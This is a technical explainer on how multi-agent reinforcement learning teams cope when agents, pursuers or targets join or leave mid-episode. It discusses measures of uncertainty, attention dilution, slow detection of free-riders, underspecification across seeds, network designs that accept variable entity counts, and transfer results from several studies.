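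To measure *seed spread*, the tester trains several copies of the policy with different seeds, averages each copy's return over many episodes, and calculates how far apart the averages are. A large spread means that performance depends heavily on the seed. Designers can then train many copies and deploy one that tests well, as long as the tests resemble the conditions the team will face.

*Variation between episodes* is how much a single trained copy's return changes with the starting positions and with when and where newcomers enter. Picking a better copy may reduce this variation but won't remove it. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports the spread across repeated runs of a fixed policy separately from the risk of a very bad run. An average can hide that risk. For example, a policy that always scores close to −20 has about the same average as one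 that scores −5 in nine episodes out of ten and −155 in the tenth.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) runs each trained policy repeatedly and measures its bad runs with *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For the worst tenth, the steady policy would score about −20 and the erratic one about −155. The paper separately measures consistency across training runs by the range that contains the middle half of the runs.

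*Randomness of action choice* is how much an agent's actions might vary in exactly the same situation. QMIX agents explore during training by sometimes choosing an action at random. In the settings that Koh and colleagues list for Tag, the probability of a random choice starts at 1 and falls to 0.3 over 4 million steps, but training stops after 3 million. If the decline is linear, agents are still choosing at random almost half the time when training ends. In testing they always take the highest-scoring action, so a return recorded during training is a poor baseline for a test return. Hiding randomly chosen entities from an agent brings some randomness back, because the same situation can then produce different observations and different actions.

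*Model uncertainty* is how uncertain the policy's action scores are in the current situation. An ordinary QMIX network scores each action but doesn't indicate how reliable the score is. One way to estimate this is to give the same observation to an *ensemble*, several separately trained copies of the network, and measure how much their scores differ. For example, five copies might score "left" between 2.9 and 3.1 before a newcomer arrives and between −1 and 4 afterwards, a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

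The other three measures require repeated trials, but disagreement between copies of the policy can be measured during an episode, so a system could use it to decide when to slow down or call for help. However, copies trained on the same range may all choose the same bad action with high confidence.

### What five seeds can show

Koh and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean variation between training seeds. For each method and test, they trained copies with five seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of the copies' final returns. These figures measure how much the outcome of training varies, but not how often a given copy fails or whether it could detect that it was about to fail.

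The figures also include some variation between episodes. The published settings list 15 test episodes per evaluation. If a copy's return had a standard deviation of 20 across episodes, its 15-episode average would have a standard error of about 5, and chance alone could make five identical copies appear to differ by that much.

Like the rewards, the standard deviations across seeds depend on each task's reward scale. Across the 13 methods, they range from about 9 to 244 in Spread and from about 42 to 5,006 in Repel. The larger values don't show that training is less reliable in Repel, because a single agent far outside the square can lower the team's reward by 25 points per step.

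Five seeds are enough to reveal a large difference in average return. If all five copies trained with a remedy beat all five trained without it, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 252. The evidence is much weaker when the results overlap. If returns are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the mean of five seeds extends about 1.24 standard deviations to either side.

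The spread is harder to estimate. With five seeds and the same bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 10 is compatible with a true value from about 6 to 29. The measured standard deviations of two methods would have to differ by a factor of about three for a single test to show, at the usual 5% level, that one method has a smaller spread. Koh and colleagues also compare the spread across all 12 tests, which is better evidence of a general tendency, but someone deploying a team in one task cannot rely on that average.

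Rare failures are likely to go unnoticed. If one copy in ten learns a policy that collapses when a pursuer enters, there is a 59% chance that five seeds will include no such copy. A 95% chance of catching at least one requires 29 seeds. Few researchers have the compute to train 29 copies of every method they compare, but a designer who has settled on one method needs to do it only once. Testing only the copy that will be deployed, over several hundred episodes, may take even less compute, since the other copies' failures do not matter once it has been chosen.

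## Finding out why rewards fall and results become less predictable

When a team's return drops after a new pursuer enters, the network may be processing information about the pursuer incorrectly, or it may be processing it correctly while the agents get in each other's way. These faults need different fixes. If the network has no trained weights for a ninth entity, more practice with arrivals does little. A better network does little to stop agents from all running to the same target. Testers can usually tell the causes apart by running the trained policy in a simulator, without further training.

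### Untrained weights for the extra inputs

In Tag, the observation grows from at most 53 numbers in training to as many as 77 in the tests, so a plain feed-forward network has no trained weights for the last 24 inputs. If its first layer has 128 units, the network needs 3,072 new weights before the test begins, in addition to the 6,784 trained ones.

Koh and colleagues point out that nothing in a plain network determines how to set the new weights. If they are all zero, the extra entities don't affect the agent's actions. If they are random, the extra entities add noise, and a pursuer approaching from the left may raise the score for "left". Copying an existing pursuer's weights is a better guess, but the two pursuers' contributions then add up to totals that the later layers may never have processed.

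Some weights inside the training range may also be poorly trained. All eight entities are present only in the one in nine training episodes that start with three agents and three pursuers, and only after both newcomers have entered. If the software fills the list from the top, the last entity's inputs are blank the rest of the time.

To check for this cause, a tester can save some observations with more than eight entities and redraw the untrained weights 20 times. If the highest-scoring action often changes between draws, those weights determine what the agent does. The tester can also move the new pursuer within a saved observation. If the action scores stay the same even when the pursuer is right beside the agent, the agent isn't responding to the pursuer's position.

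Attention networks avoid the problem of untrained weights by using the same weights for every entity, so comparing them with plain networks gives a rough idea of how much that problem matters. Koh and colleagues ran tests in which the counts start outside the training range and rise further mid-episode. In Tag, QMIX with attention did much better than plain QMIX, averaging −14 against −42 when agents entered and −27 against −63 when pursuers did. In Spread, plain QMIX was slightly ahead when targets entered, at −243 against −252, but this difference was much smaller than the variation across seeds for either network. Untrained weights may explain the gap in Tag, although the two networks might differ as much inside the training range. In Spread, untrained weights are unlikely to be the main problem.

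### Attention divided among more entities

An attention network gives each entity a score $s_k$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information about all the entities. The usual way to calculate the weights is the *softmax* function:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a dangerous pursuer scores 3 above every other entity. Among eight entities, its weight is $e^3/(e^3+7)$, or about 0.74. Among twelve, it is $e^3/(e^3+11)$, or about 0.65. Later layers trained with eight entities then receive averages in which the pursuer counts for less than it did in training.

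The size of the effect depends on how far the important entity's score stands above the rest:

| Entities present | Weight if it scores 3 above the rest | Weight if it scores 6 above the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution is inevitable as the number of items $n$ grows without limit. If the scores stay between fixed limits, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In the paper's experiments, a model trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention towards equal weights on larger sets. But going from eight entities to twelve would hardly affect a network that has learned a gap of 6 between scores.

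Koh and colleagues argue that attention networks perform worse outside their training range because they have never processed so many entities at once. Testers can check whether dilution is the reason by recording the attention weight on the nearest pursuer as the number of entities grows. If the weight falls, they can restore it by raising the pursuer's score. In the example with a gap of 3, adding 0.45 to the score brings the pursuer's weight among twelve entities back to 0.74. If the team's return then recovers, dilution was the cause.

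Restoring the weight won't help if the problem is that several newcomers matter at once. Two pursuers that both score 3 above the other ten entities get a weight of about 0.40 each. If one is on the left and the other on the right, the average of their positions lies between them, where there may be no pursuer. Real networks average more detailed descriptions than positions alone, and training with up to four pursuers should help them keep some of this information separate, but they weren't trained with seven.

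### A lone free-rider in a larger team

In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) examined input scale and attention in a policy trained in teams of six. The policy then worked in teams of 12, 24 and 48 without further training. Team size did not change during an episode.

In Savcı's game, agents share one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps, and each agent either claims it or yields. A sole claimer receives the whole unit. If several agents claim, part of the unit goes to waste and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has collected least. The team tries to share evenly, but some episodes include *free-riders*, agents that claim for their own benefit. The others have to notice a free-rider and claim against it. In the harshest setting, a contested step wastes 90% of the unit, so if one cooperator and one free-rider both claim, each gets 0.05, whereas the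 free-rider would get 1 by claiming alone.

Savcı measures the harm with $\rho$, the free-riders' share of the resource divided by their fair share. $\rho$ is 1 when free-riders take only their fair share, and $N$ when a lone free-rider in a team of $N$ takes everything. At 90% waste, $\rho$ was about 2.5 in teams of six, 9 in teams of 24 and 20 in teams of 48.

A large team alone did not cause the problem. When Savcı kept one free-rider for every six agents, the policy coped well, and $\rho$ fell from 2.5 in teams of six to 1.5 in teams of 48. Some inputs have a different typical size in a larger team, so Savcı also tried a version whose inputs keep the same scale whatever the team size, but $\rho$ in teams of 24 was still 9.2. The policy's attention also stayed proportionally as sharp in large teams as in small ones.

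Slow detection of the free-rider hurt the larger teams. A lone free-rider is one sixth of a team of six but only one forty-eighth of a team of 48, so it has less effect on any average over the larger team. In teams of 48, the other agents hardly claimed for about the first 30 steps, which let the free-rider collect whole units.

Savcı concludes that attention dilution was not the cause, but this holds only in a narrow sense. In the Tag example, the dangerous pursuer has about 20 times the weight of any other entity, whether there are eight entities or twelve, yet its weight falls from 0.74 with eight to 0.65 with twelve. Savcı's measurement shows that the network can still pick out the right agent, but it does not rule out the shrinking weight as a cause, which is part of Savcı's own explanation.

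The best evidence for slow detection comes from Savcı's changes to the policy. Savcı added an input that shows who claimed at the last step, and a branch that passes on the strongest sign of free-riding, which does not shrink as the team grows, instead of an average. Together, the two additions reduced $\rho$ from 20.2 to 6.9 in teams of 48, and from 8.9 to 4.6 in teams of 24. At 90% waste, the extra input did not help without the branch.

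Even fast detection leaves some harm. Savcı estimates the remaining $\rho$ as

$$\rho \approx \frac{NL}{L + (T-L)(1-c)}$$

where $L$ is the number of steps before the team reacts, $T$ the length of the episode and $c$ the share that a contested step wastes. With 48 agents, 100 steps and 90% waste, a delay of two steps gives a $\rho$ of about 8. The formula is only a rough guide, because for a delay of 30 steps it gives 39, almost twice the value that Savcı measured.

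The rise in $\rho$ also makes the original policy look worse than it was. The free-rider took about 42% of the resource both in a team of six, where $\rho$ was 2.5, and in a team of 48, where $\rho$ was 20.2. $\rho$ rose because the free-rider's fair share was eight times smaller in the larger team. Still, the larger team could have done better, since the modified policy held the free-rider to about 14%.

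Training on more team sizes did not solve the problem. Savcı trained a policy on teams of 4, 6, 8 and 12 and tested it in teams of 24. At 90% waste, it did no better than the policy trained only on teams of 6. Both policies had a $\rho$ of 4.5 in this comparison, about half the value in the other experiments, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution.

Slow detection matters most when agents have to infer something from behaviour, such as which robot has broken down. It matters less in Tag, where a new pursuer's type and position appear in the observation at once. To measure the delay in any task, a tester can run the same episode twice from the same saved state, with and without the newcomer, and count the steps until the older agents' actions differ. If the delay grows with team size, evidence about the newcomer is being obscured by information about the other entities.

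### A division of labour that no longer fits

Agents can perceive every newcomer correctly and still fail because their coordination depended on the original number of agents. Suppose a Tag team has learned to use one agent as a decoy. Pursuers always chase the nearest agent, so the decoy leads them around one side of the square while its teammates stay on the other. A new pursuer that enters on the teammates' side is nearest to one of them and ignores the decoy. The agents may know exactly where the new pursuer is, but they have never learned what to do when the decoy fails.

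Adding teammates can also cause problems. If four agents have each learned to cover a quarter of the area in Spread, a fifth and sixth agent running the same policy may follow two of the others.

In Spread, a well-coordinated team of six should never do worse than a team of four with the same targets, so a tester can run both teams from the same starting positions and compare their returns. If the larger team has a lower return, the additional agents are disrupting the others. The tester can also have a planning program assign agents to targets, leaving only the movement to the learned policy. If the return then recovers, the agents can still reach their targets but divide them poorly among themselves.

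An early test suggests that a division of labour can extend somewhat beyond the training range. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the boxes in place so that the seekers could not use them. During the preparation phase, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

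Baker and colleagues trained with one to three hiders. In tests with four to six hiders from the start of each episode, the hiders' reward declined very gradually. It also fell slowly when the tests had more ramps or boxes than training had.

Part of the decline with extra hiders comes from the scoring rule. The hiders earn 1 at each step if all of them are hidden, and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. Suppose each hider stays hidden 90% of the time, independently of the others. All members of a team of three are hidden 73% of the time, and the team earns 0.46 per step on average. For a team of six, those figures fall to 53% and 0.06, although each hider is as skilled as before. Hiders that share a shelter are hidden or exposed together, so the real effect is probably smaller.

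The gradual decline is therefore encouraging, but the conditions were easier than they would be with a mid-episode change. All the hiders were there from the start and had 96 steps to prepare before the seekers could move. A hider that arrived after its teammates had locked themselves into a shelter would be left outside.

### Arrivals in the middle of an episode

When an entity is added, the agents already present have memories of a game with fewer entities. In Koh and colleagues' settings for Tag, each agent's memory consists of 128 numbers. After 100 steps of avoiding a single pursuer on the left, these numbers may keep steering the agent right even when a second pursuer enters on that side. The agent may also be moving fast to the right already, or be cornered. A new teammate has the opposite problem, because it starts with an empty memory.

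A simulator makes it possible to change one of these conditions at a time. The tester saves the state at the moment of arrival, makes one of the following changes, and runs the rest of the episode:

| Change at the moment of arrival | Cause if the return rises |
|---|---|
| Clear the older agents' memories | Their memories no longer suit the situation |
| Give the new agent the memory it would have built by watching from the start | It lacks history |
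| Move the older agents to new random positions | Their earlier course has left them badly placed |

Each change can also help or hurt the team by itself, since clearing a memory removes useful information and new positions may happen to be safer. The tester should therefore make the same changes in episodes without an arrival, measure their effect, and subtract it. Those episodes have no new agent whose memory could be cleared, so the tester can instead blank an ordinary agent's memory and measure how much reward the team loses.

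A network with memory can also learn habits from the pattern of arrivals in training. In Tag, exactly one pursuer enters during every training episode. The network could learn to keep away from the edges until that pursuer arrives and to use the whole square afterwards. This would be sensible in training but dangerous in a test where two pursuers enter. If the return drops much more after the second arrival than after the first, the tester can compare episodes that have the same number of pursuers after the latest arrival, but where that arrival is the first in some episodes and the second in others. If the size of the drop still depends on the order, this suggests that the network learned a habit from the training schedule.

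*Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (Wu, Lauriere and colleagues, 2025) tests a true mid-episode change on a much larger scale. A *mean-field game* describes a population so large that each agent responds to how the crowd is distributed, not to particular individuals. In the exploration task, 500 agents move around an 11-by-11 grid for 30 steps and try to avoid crowded cells, so they should end up spread evenly. Each agent pursues its own reward, so the agents are not a cooperative team.

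The population still spread out evenly when 200 agents joined partway through, but not when 2,500 joined. The 200 agents made up 29% of the combined population and the 2,500 made up 83%, so the larger group changed the crowd's distribution far more.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the large group had too little time to spread out, and that training had not prepared the policy for such an arrival. In training, the population started in one area and spread from there, so the policy had little experience of dense crowds appearing late in an episode. Input size and memory cannot explain the failure. The policy's input contains the share of the population in each cell, so it has the same length for 500 agents as for 3,000, and the policy has no memory of earlier steps.

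The test does not show which of these reasons matters more. Crossing the grid between opposite corners takes at least 20 steps, so a group that joins late in a corner could not spread evenly under any policy. Researchers could separate the effect of limited time from the effect of training by having the 2,500 agents join at several different times and comparing the result with that of a policy trained on such arrivals.

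### Why copies of the same policy drift apart

Training determines how a network behaves in the situations it encounters, but not how it behaves beyond them. Suppose each agent needs a caution level that depends on the number of pursuers $n$, and training includes one to four pursuers. Two copies of the network might learn different rules:

$$f(n) = n \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(n) = \min(n, 4)$$

The two rules give identical answers for one to four pursuers, so both fit every training episode. With seven pursuers, $f$ gives 7 and $g$ still gives 4. Which rule a copy learns depends on its random starting weights and the order of its experiences. More training with up to four pursuers would not favour either rule. Researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that several solutions fit the training data equally well.

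If three of five copies learn $f$ and two learn $g$, the standard deviation of their caution levels is zero with four pursuers, 0.55 with five and 1.6 with seven. Their behaviour can diverge much more abruptly. If agents leave a corner only when their caution level exceeds 4.5, the copies with $f$ leave when the fifth pursuer arrives, while those with $g$ stay.

Small differences also accumulate over an episode. If two copies choose different actions in 1% of situations, they have a 63% chance of differing at least once in 100 steps. After that, the agents are in different places and receive different observations. Teammates usually all run the same copy and share its faults, so they do not average out these differences.

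Seed spread, one of the several meanings of "uncertainty" in this field, therefore tends to rise when the average return falls. Suppose a copy collapses with probability $p$, and a collapse costs $D$ points of return. The average return falls by $pD$, and the standard deviation between copies is

$$D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If one copy in five collapses, the average falls by $0.2D$ and the spread is $0.4D$. If every copy collapses, the average falls by $D$ but the spread is zero, so a small spread alone doesn't show that a policy is good.

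Koh and colleagues' results for Repel fit this pattern. When new agents entered, two general-purpose methods from outside multi-agent learning averaged around −12,500 and −12,800, with spreads of only about 530 and 210. UPDeT, a method for teams of varying size, averaged −2,645 with a spread of 5,006. Four copies with returns near −140 and one near −12,700 would produce almost exactly UPDeT's average and spread. The results with new pursuers also fit four passable copies and one that collapsed. Other combinations of returns are possible, but the averages look more like one copy failing than all five declining moderately.

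A copy of the policy may also have performed poorly before the number of agents or obstacles went outside the training range. Savcı compared two ways of combining information about other agents in teams of six, the size used in training. With 90% waste, attention gave a $\rho$ of 1.16 with a spread of 0.20, while a recurrent network gave 1.99 with a spread of 1.50. A change in team size cannot explain these differences between copies.

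A tester can separate the two sources of spread by running every copy in the same set of Tag episodes with four, five, six and seven pursuers. If the copies score alike with four but their scores diverge from five onwards, they are extrapolating differently. If their scores already differ with four, the training method is unreliable even within its range. If the best copies with four pursuers are no better than the others with six, designers who choose a copy by its training return are choosing more or less at random for the conditions they are worried about.

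## Choosing a network that accepts any number of entities

When a new pursuer enters Tag, the software has to fit the six numbers describing it into the network's input. The simplest way is to reserve blank slots for newcomers. Designers can also list only the nearest entities, or pass every entity through the same small network and combine the results. If agents can act on particular entities, such as by attacking them, the list of actions may have to grow too.

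### Padding to a fixed maximum

A padded observation has a fixed number of slots, and the software fills unused ones with a constant, usually zero. With 12 entity slots, an observation in Tag would always have 77 numbers, even as entities arrive and fill blank slots or leave and empty them. A *mask* records which slots are in use, so that the network can distinguish a blank slot from an entity standing still at the centre of the square. In Tag, the type numbers already serve as a mask, because every real entity has a 1 in one of them.

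Padding alone does not fix untrained weights in a plain network, because the weights for slots that stay blank throughout training keep their random starting values. Assigning entities to random slots in each episode trains the weights for every slot and adds almost no overhead. But a network trained with at most eight entities has still never combined more than eight filled slots at once.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *ADAPT* that padding to a large maximum wastes computation in small games and still fails once the number of objects exceeds that maximum. The waste hardly matters with a few dozen entities, but the limit does, so designers should decide in advance what happens when a thirteenth entity enters a 12-slot game. Leaving out the most distant entity is usually better than letting the program crash.

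The values in blank slots can also affect a plain network. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, trained teams of three for StarCraft battles, then changed the values in the unused teammate slots. A plain network won 46% of battles when these slots held zeros, 41% when they held an average of the real teammates, and 57% when they held strong random noise. Results varied about as much between random seeds, so these differences don't show that noise is a good filler, but the blank slots clearly influenced the agents' choices. A network with masked attention, which gives blank slots a weight of zero, behaved identically with zeros and with copies or averages of real teammates, and almost identically with noise.

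Padding can also be useful in the simulator. In *TeamHOI*, Lionar and Lee (2026) trained teams of simulated humanoids to carry a table in a simulator that required every parallel copy of the scene to contain the same number of humanoids. They parked the spare humanoids on a platform above the scene, switched off their controllers, and excluded them from observations, rewards and training updates. Lionar and Lee kept the size of each team fixed, but designers could create a mid-episode arrival by moving a parked humanoid into play.

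### Listing only the nearest entities

An agent may not need to know about every entity. *PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) uses a version of Spread in which each agent observes its own position and velocity, the three nearest targets and the three nearest teammates, so the observation has the same length in a team of four as in a team of ten.

When the network's input lists only the three nearest entities, a newcomer enters the list only if it is closer than the third, which then drops out. When a listed entity leaves, the fourth nearest joins the list. The number of weights depends on the length of the list, not the number of entities present, so adding an entity never brings untrained weights into use.

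The drawback is that agents cannot observe some entities. Suppose ten agents and nine targets are on the left side of the square when a tenth target enters in the far right corner. If every agent has three closer targets, none of them observes the new one or has a reason to go there. More training cannot solve this because the network never receives the information. The omission matters less in Tag, where the fourth-nearest pursuer is rarely the next to make contact, but that pursuer may be blocking the escape route.

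For obstacles, designers should define "nearest" by distance to the surface, because the centre of a long wall may be far away while its edge is right beside a robot. For moving entities, the time until contact may work better. A pursuer 1.0 away that closes 0.5 per step arrives in two steps, while stationary debris 0.6 away may never be in the agent's path. Keeping a separate list for each entity type stops debris from crowding out teammates.

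A related option is to include every entity within a fixed sensing range. The number of entities still varies, so this needs either padding or a network that accepts a list of any length, but physical space can limit how many slots the padded input needs. On a grid with at most one entity per cell, an agent that sees two cells in every direction can observe at most 24 others at once.

Limited sensing helps agents handle mid-episode changes. A newcomer entering an agent's range looks the same as an existing entity entering it, so training with a fixed number of entities already exposes each agent to many arrivals and departures. This training doesn't prepare agents for newcomers that appear in the middle of their range, or for so many newcomers that their surroundings become more crowded than in training. A short range also leaves little time to react.

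### Using the same encoder for every entity

Designers can avoid slots altogether by running each entity's numbers $x_k$ through the same small network, called an *encoder* and written $\phi$ here, and averaging the outputs:

$$z = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \phi(x_k)$$

In Tag, a first encoder layer with 128 units has 768 weights for an entity's six numbers, whether the game contains two entities or 200. The average gains one term when an entity arrives and loses one when an entity leaves. The order of the entities doesn't affect the average.

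However, averaging the outputs loses the number of entities, because two pursuers at the same spot give the same average as one. Adding the outputs without dividing by $n$ keeps the number, but when there are more entities than in training, the later layers receive larger totals than they were trained on. Taking the maximum of each output keeps the largest value and ignores how many entities share it.

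*PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a firefighting team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each feature, so that different teams are less likely to look the same. But three firefighters with 2, 1 and 0 units of suppressant still have the same four statistics as six with 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Summarizing each feature separately also loses which values belong to the same firefighter. If one firefighter is near a fire and another is far away, the summary is the same whichever of them has the suppressant.

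Attention keeps more of this information because it calculates each entity's weight from that entity's features before averaging. In TeamHOI, the table-carrying agents describe each teammate with nine numbers: two for position, six for heading and one for the angle between the two agents around the table. The same network weights process every teammate's numbers. Attention still averages, so an important entity's share of the average can shrink as others enter.

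The amount of computation also grows with the number of entities. If each agent compares every entity with every other at each step, it makes 144 comparisons for 12 entities and 250,000 for 500. Lionar and Lee reduce this by comparing the agent's own information with each teammate's, but not the teammates' with one another's.

The parts of the system that run only during training may have a fixed size as well:

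| Part of the system | Do its weights depend on the number of entities? |
|---|---|
| First layer of a padded plain network | Yes, each slot has its own |
| First layer with a nearest-three list | No, only on the length of the list |
| Shared encoder or attention | No |
| Output layer with a separate output for each target | Yes |
| Output layer that scores every target with the same weights | No |
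| Standard QMIX mixing network (training only) | Yes, it has one input per agent |
| Critic that averages over agents (training only) | No |

A *critic* is a network that estimates future reward during training and is not needed afterwards. If the team size varies during training, the critic must handle that variation even when each agent's own observation has a fixed length. Akman and Kucharski compared a padded critic with one that treats the team as a set. In Spread, on team sizes not seen in training, the set critic raised the average return only slightly, from −86.1 to −84.4.

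Their own method, PC3D, also uses the critic as a teacher. During training, the critic condenses all the agents' observations into a fixed number of summaries and combines these into an individual summary for each agent. Each agent's network learns to predict that agent's summary from what the agent has observed so far. After training, the agent uses this prediction to adjust its decisions without communicating with the others. An agent that can observe only three teammates may thus be able to infer something about the rest.

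PC3D raised the return on unseen team sizes in Spread to −79.2, a 5.2-point gain over the set critic. Without the teaching step the return was −80.7, so most of the gain came from other changes to the network. Teaching may help more in a warehouse game, where removing it reduced the return from 7.7 to 6.1, but the spread across seeds was almost 3. The team size never changed during an episode, and Akman and Kucharski leave such changes to future work. If an agent joined mid-episode, its teammates' predictions would depend partly on memories of the smaller team.

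### Actions that refer to entities

In Tag, the agents always choose from the same five actions. But in a StarCraft battle, "attack enemy 3" is a separate action from "attack enemy 4", so a new enemy adds an action for which a conventional output layer has no weights. UPDeT, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead calculates the score for attacking an enemy from the network's description of that enemy. It uses the same weights for every enemy, so the list of actions can grow and shrink with the list of entities.

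PLATO applies this idea to fires. Each firefighter combines a description of the team, $q$, with a description of each fire, $k_x$, to give the fire a score:

$$u_x = \mathbf{v}^\top \tanh(W_K k_x + W_q q)$$

Training sets the vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_q$, and their sizes don't depend on the number of fires or firefighters. The network scores the option of doing nothing in the same way. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, from which the firefighter draws its action.

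Suppose fire A scores 2, fire B scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If fire C ignites with a score of 1.5, its probability is 0.29, and the other three fall to 0.47, 0.17 and 0.06. Fire A is still 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as fire B, because a fire's score depends only on that fire and on the team.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove a similar result for departing agents. It applies to a version of PLATO that builds $q$ by attention over the team. If $e_j$ is the score that the deciding agent gives to agent $j$, and $\alpha_j$ the resulting attention weight, then

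$$\log \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_{j'}} = e_j - e_{j'}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on any third agent. Suppose firefighter 1 gives weights of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to firefighter 2 and 0.2 to firefighter 3. If firefighter 2 leaves, the other two weights become 0.71 and 0.29. Their ratio is still 2.5, so the departure alone cannot change which remaining agent gets more weight.

This result covers much less than it may seem to:

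- It compares the weights at a single step, with the remaining agents' features unchanged. One step later, a fire may have grown or a firefighter may have used up suppressant, and the order can change.
- It concerns how much attention each teammate gets. The departure still alters $q$, which can change which fire the agent prefers. In an example from the paper, three firefighters are attacking a large fire together when one leaves, and the other two may then switch to smaller fires.
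- The actor in the main experiments uses the mean, variance, minimum and maximum instead of attention, so it has no attention weights for the result to describe.
- The proof holds for any values of the trained weights, including random ones. It therefore cannot show that the team's response to a departure is a good one.

The fixed order may even be a disadvantage. If firefighter 2 was the only one who could reach a fire and firefighter 3 is its natural substitute, firefighter 3 should become more important when firefighter 2 leaves. A network can learn this if the agents' descriptions influence one another before it calculates the weights, but then the proof no longer applies.

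### Training each agent separately

QMIX uses every agent's observations during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that collecting them takes substantial resources in large teams and may be unacceptable when observations are private. In ADAPT, each agent trains its own network on its own observations, its own actions and the shared reward.

ADAPT uses a technique from an earlier method, I2Q, to handle teammates that are learning at the same time. Each agent learns the value of moving from one state to another, assuming the team plays optimally, and uses this to value its own actions. Its estimates then depend less on its teammates' current behavior.

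At each step, the agent's network does the following:

1. It encodes each observed object with the same weights.
2. It updates a recurrent memory for each object.
3. It uses attention to let the objects' descriptions influence one another.
4. It scores the agent's own movements from the average description, and scores actions on an object, such as attacking it, from that object's description.

An additional training loss compares how much the observation, the memory and the attention output change between steps. It penalises small changes in memory when the surroundings change a lot, which should help the agent notice new developments.

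None of the weights depends on the number of objects, but if an object arrived mid-episode, the software would have to create a blank memory for it and keep the existing memories matched to the right objects. A new agent would also need a policy, and a team of three has three different policies it could be given.

Zhang and colleagues solve the second problem by consulting all of the trained networks at every step. Each network $k$ gets a score that they call FINE, the value it now expects divided by the value it expected at the start:

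$$F_k = \frac{\max_u Q_k(\text{now}, u)}{\max_u Q_k(\text{start}, u)}$$

The agent takes the action proposed by the network with the highest score, which is the network's current estimate divided by its estimate at the start. If one network's estimate has fallen from 10 to 8 and another's from 20 to 12, their scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent takes the first network's action. Comparing 8 with 12 directly would favour a network that overestimates everything.

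An agent that enters at step 44 has no value from the start of the episode, so designers would have to use the value from its first step instead. The score also assumes positive rewards, but rewards in Tag are never positive. If two networks both predicted −10 at the start, one that now predicts −15 would score 1.5 and one that now predicts −5 would score 0.5, so the agent would follow the network with the worse prediction. Designers would need to change the score before using it in Tag.

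In a predator-prey game, ADAPT trained with three predators and three prey and won 98% of games at that size. Without further training, it won 79% with 20 of each, compared with 64% for UPDeT and 74% for OPT, another attention method with centralised training. After training with four predators and two prey instead, OPT won more games than ADAPT with 20 of each (83% compared with 67%) but fewer with four predators and six prey (32% compared with 76%).

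The number of players was fixed within each of these games. The prey moved at random in a square that did not grow with the number of players, so 20 predators would catch some by accident. Without results for predators that move at random, it is hard to tell how much of the 79% reflects teamwork.

### Accepting a newcomer and responding well

Transfer tests show how far a policy's behaviour extends beyond the numbers it trained with. The UPDeT scores in the table come from its own authors, and all the tests ran without further training:

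| Study | Training | Test | Result | Comparison | Changes during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong | 3 against 3 | 6 against 6 | 21% wins | 38% after training at 6 against 6 | Units die, none arrive |
| Hong | 3 against 3 | 9 against 9 | 22% wins | 11% after training at 9 against 9 | Units die, none arrive |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 | 47% wins | 39% for UPDeT | Units die, none arrive |
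| Zhang and colleagues | 5 against 5 | 7 against 7 | 86% wins | 63% for UPDeT | Units die, none arrive |
| Akman and Kucharski | 1 to 8 agents | 9 or 10 agents | Return of −79.2 | −84.4 with the set critic | None |
| Lionar and Lee | 2 to 8 agents | 8 agents | 97.5% success | 42% for a baseline trained with 8 | None |
| Saleh Abadi and colleagues | 3 agents, 2 fires at the start | 3 agents, 5 fires at the start | Return of 5.0 | 27.2 for a padded method | Agents and fires come and go |

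Only the wildfire test includes arrivals during an episode, and its team never has more than the three agents it trained with. None of these tests shows what happens when an agent joins mid-episode and makes the team larger than any it trained with.

In Hong's nine against nine test, the transferred policy won twice as often as one trained at that size. This is a weak comparison, because the policy trained at nine against nine had only two million steps of training and had barely learned to win. At six against six, the policy trained at that size did better than the transferred one. Hong describes the attention policy as unaffected by the number of allies "by construction". That is true of its weights, but its win rate fell from 80% in battles of three against three to 21% at six against six.

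The wildfire results are also mixed. Saleh Abadi and colleagues first trained and tested PLATO on the same three-by-three grid, with fires that spread and also ignite at random. Its return was 80.5, against 40.8 for DICG, which pads its inputs. When they trained on a smaller grid and tested on the three-by-three grid, PLATO's return fell to 5.0, below DICG at 25.3 and DGN, another padded method, at 27.2. Under milder conditions, where fires ignited at random but did not spread, PLATO scored 80.8 and DICG 60.6. Adding a memory to PLATO raised its return in the harsher test from 5.0 to 18.5. These figures come from a single seed for the networks' starting weights, so repeating the experiment could change the ranking.

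A network that accepts any team size can still fail at some sizes, as happened in a table-carrying task. Lionar and Lee adapted an earlier method, CooHOI, in which agents observe the table but not one another, so its input is the same for any number of teammates. A version trained with two agents succeeded in 97.5% of episodes with two agents, 73% with four and 10% with eight. In the larger teams, pairs of agents competed to move the table. The TeamHOI policy, which observes teammates, succeeded in at least 97% of episodes at all three sizes. However, it was trained on teams of two to eight, so its advantage could come from observing teammates, the wider training range or both. Lionar and Lee also report that the policy generalises to teams of 16.

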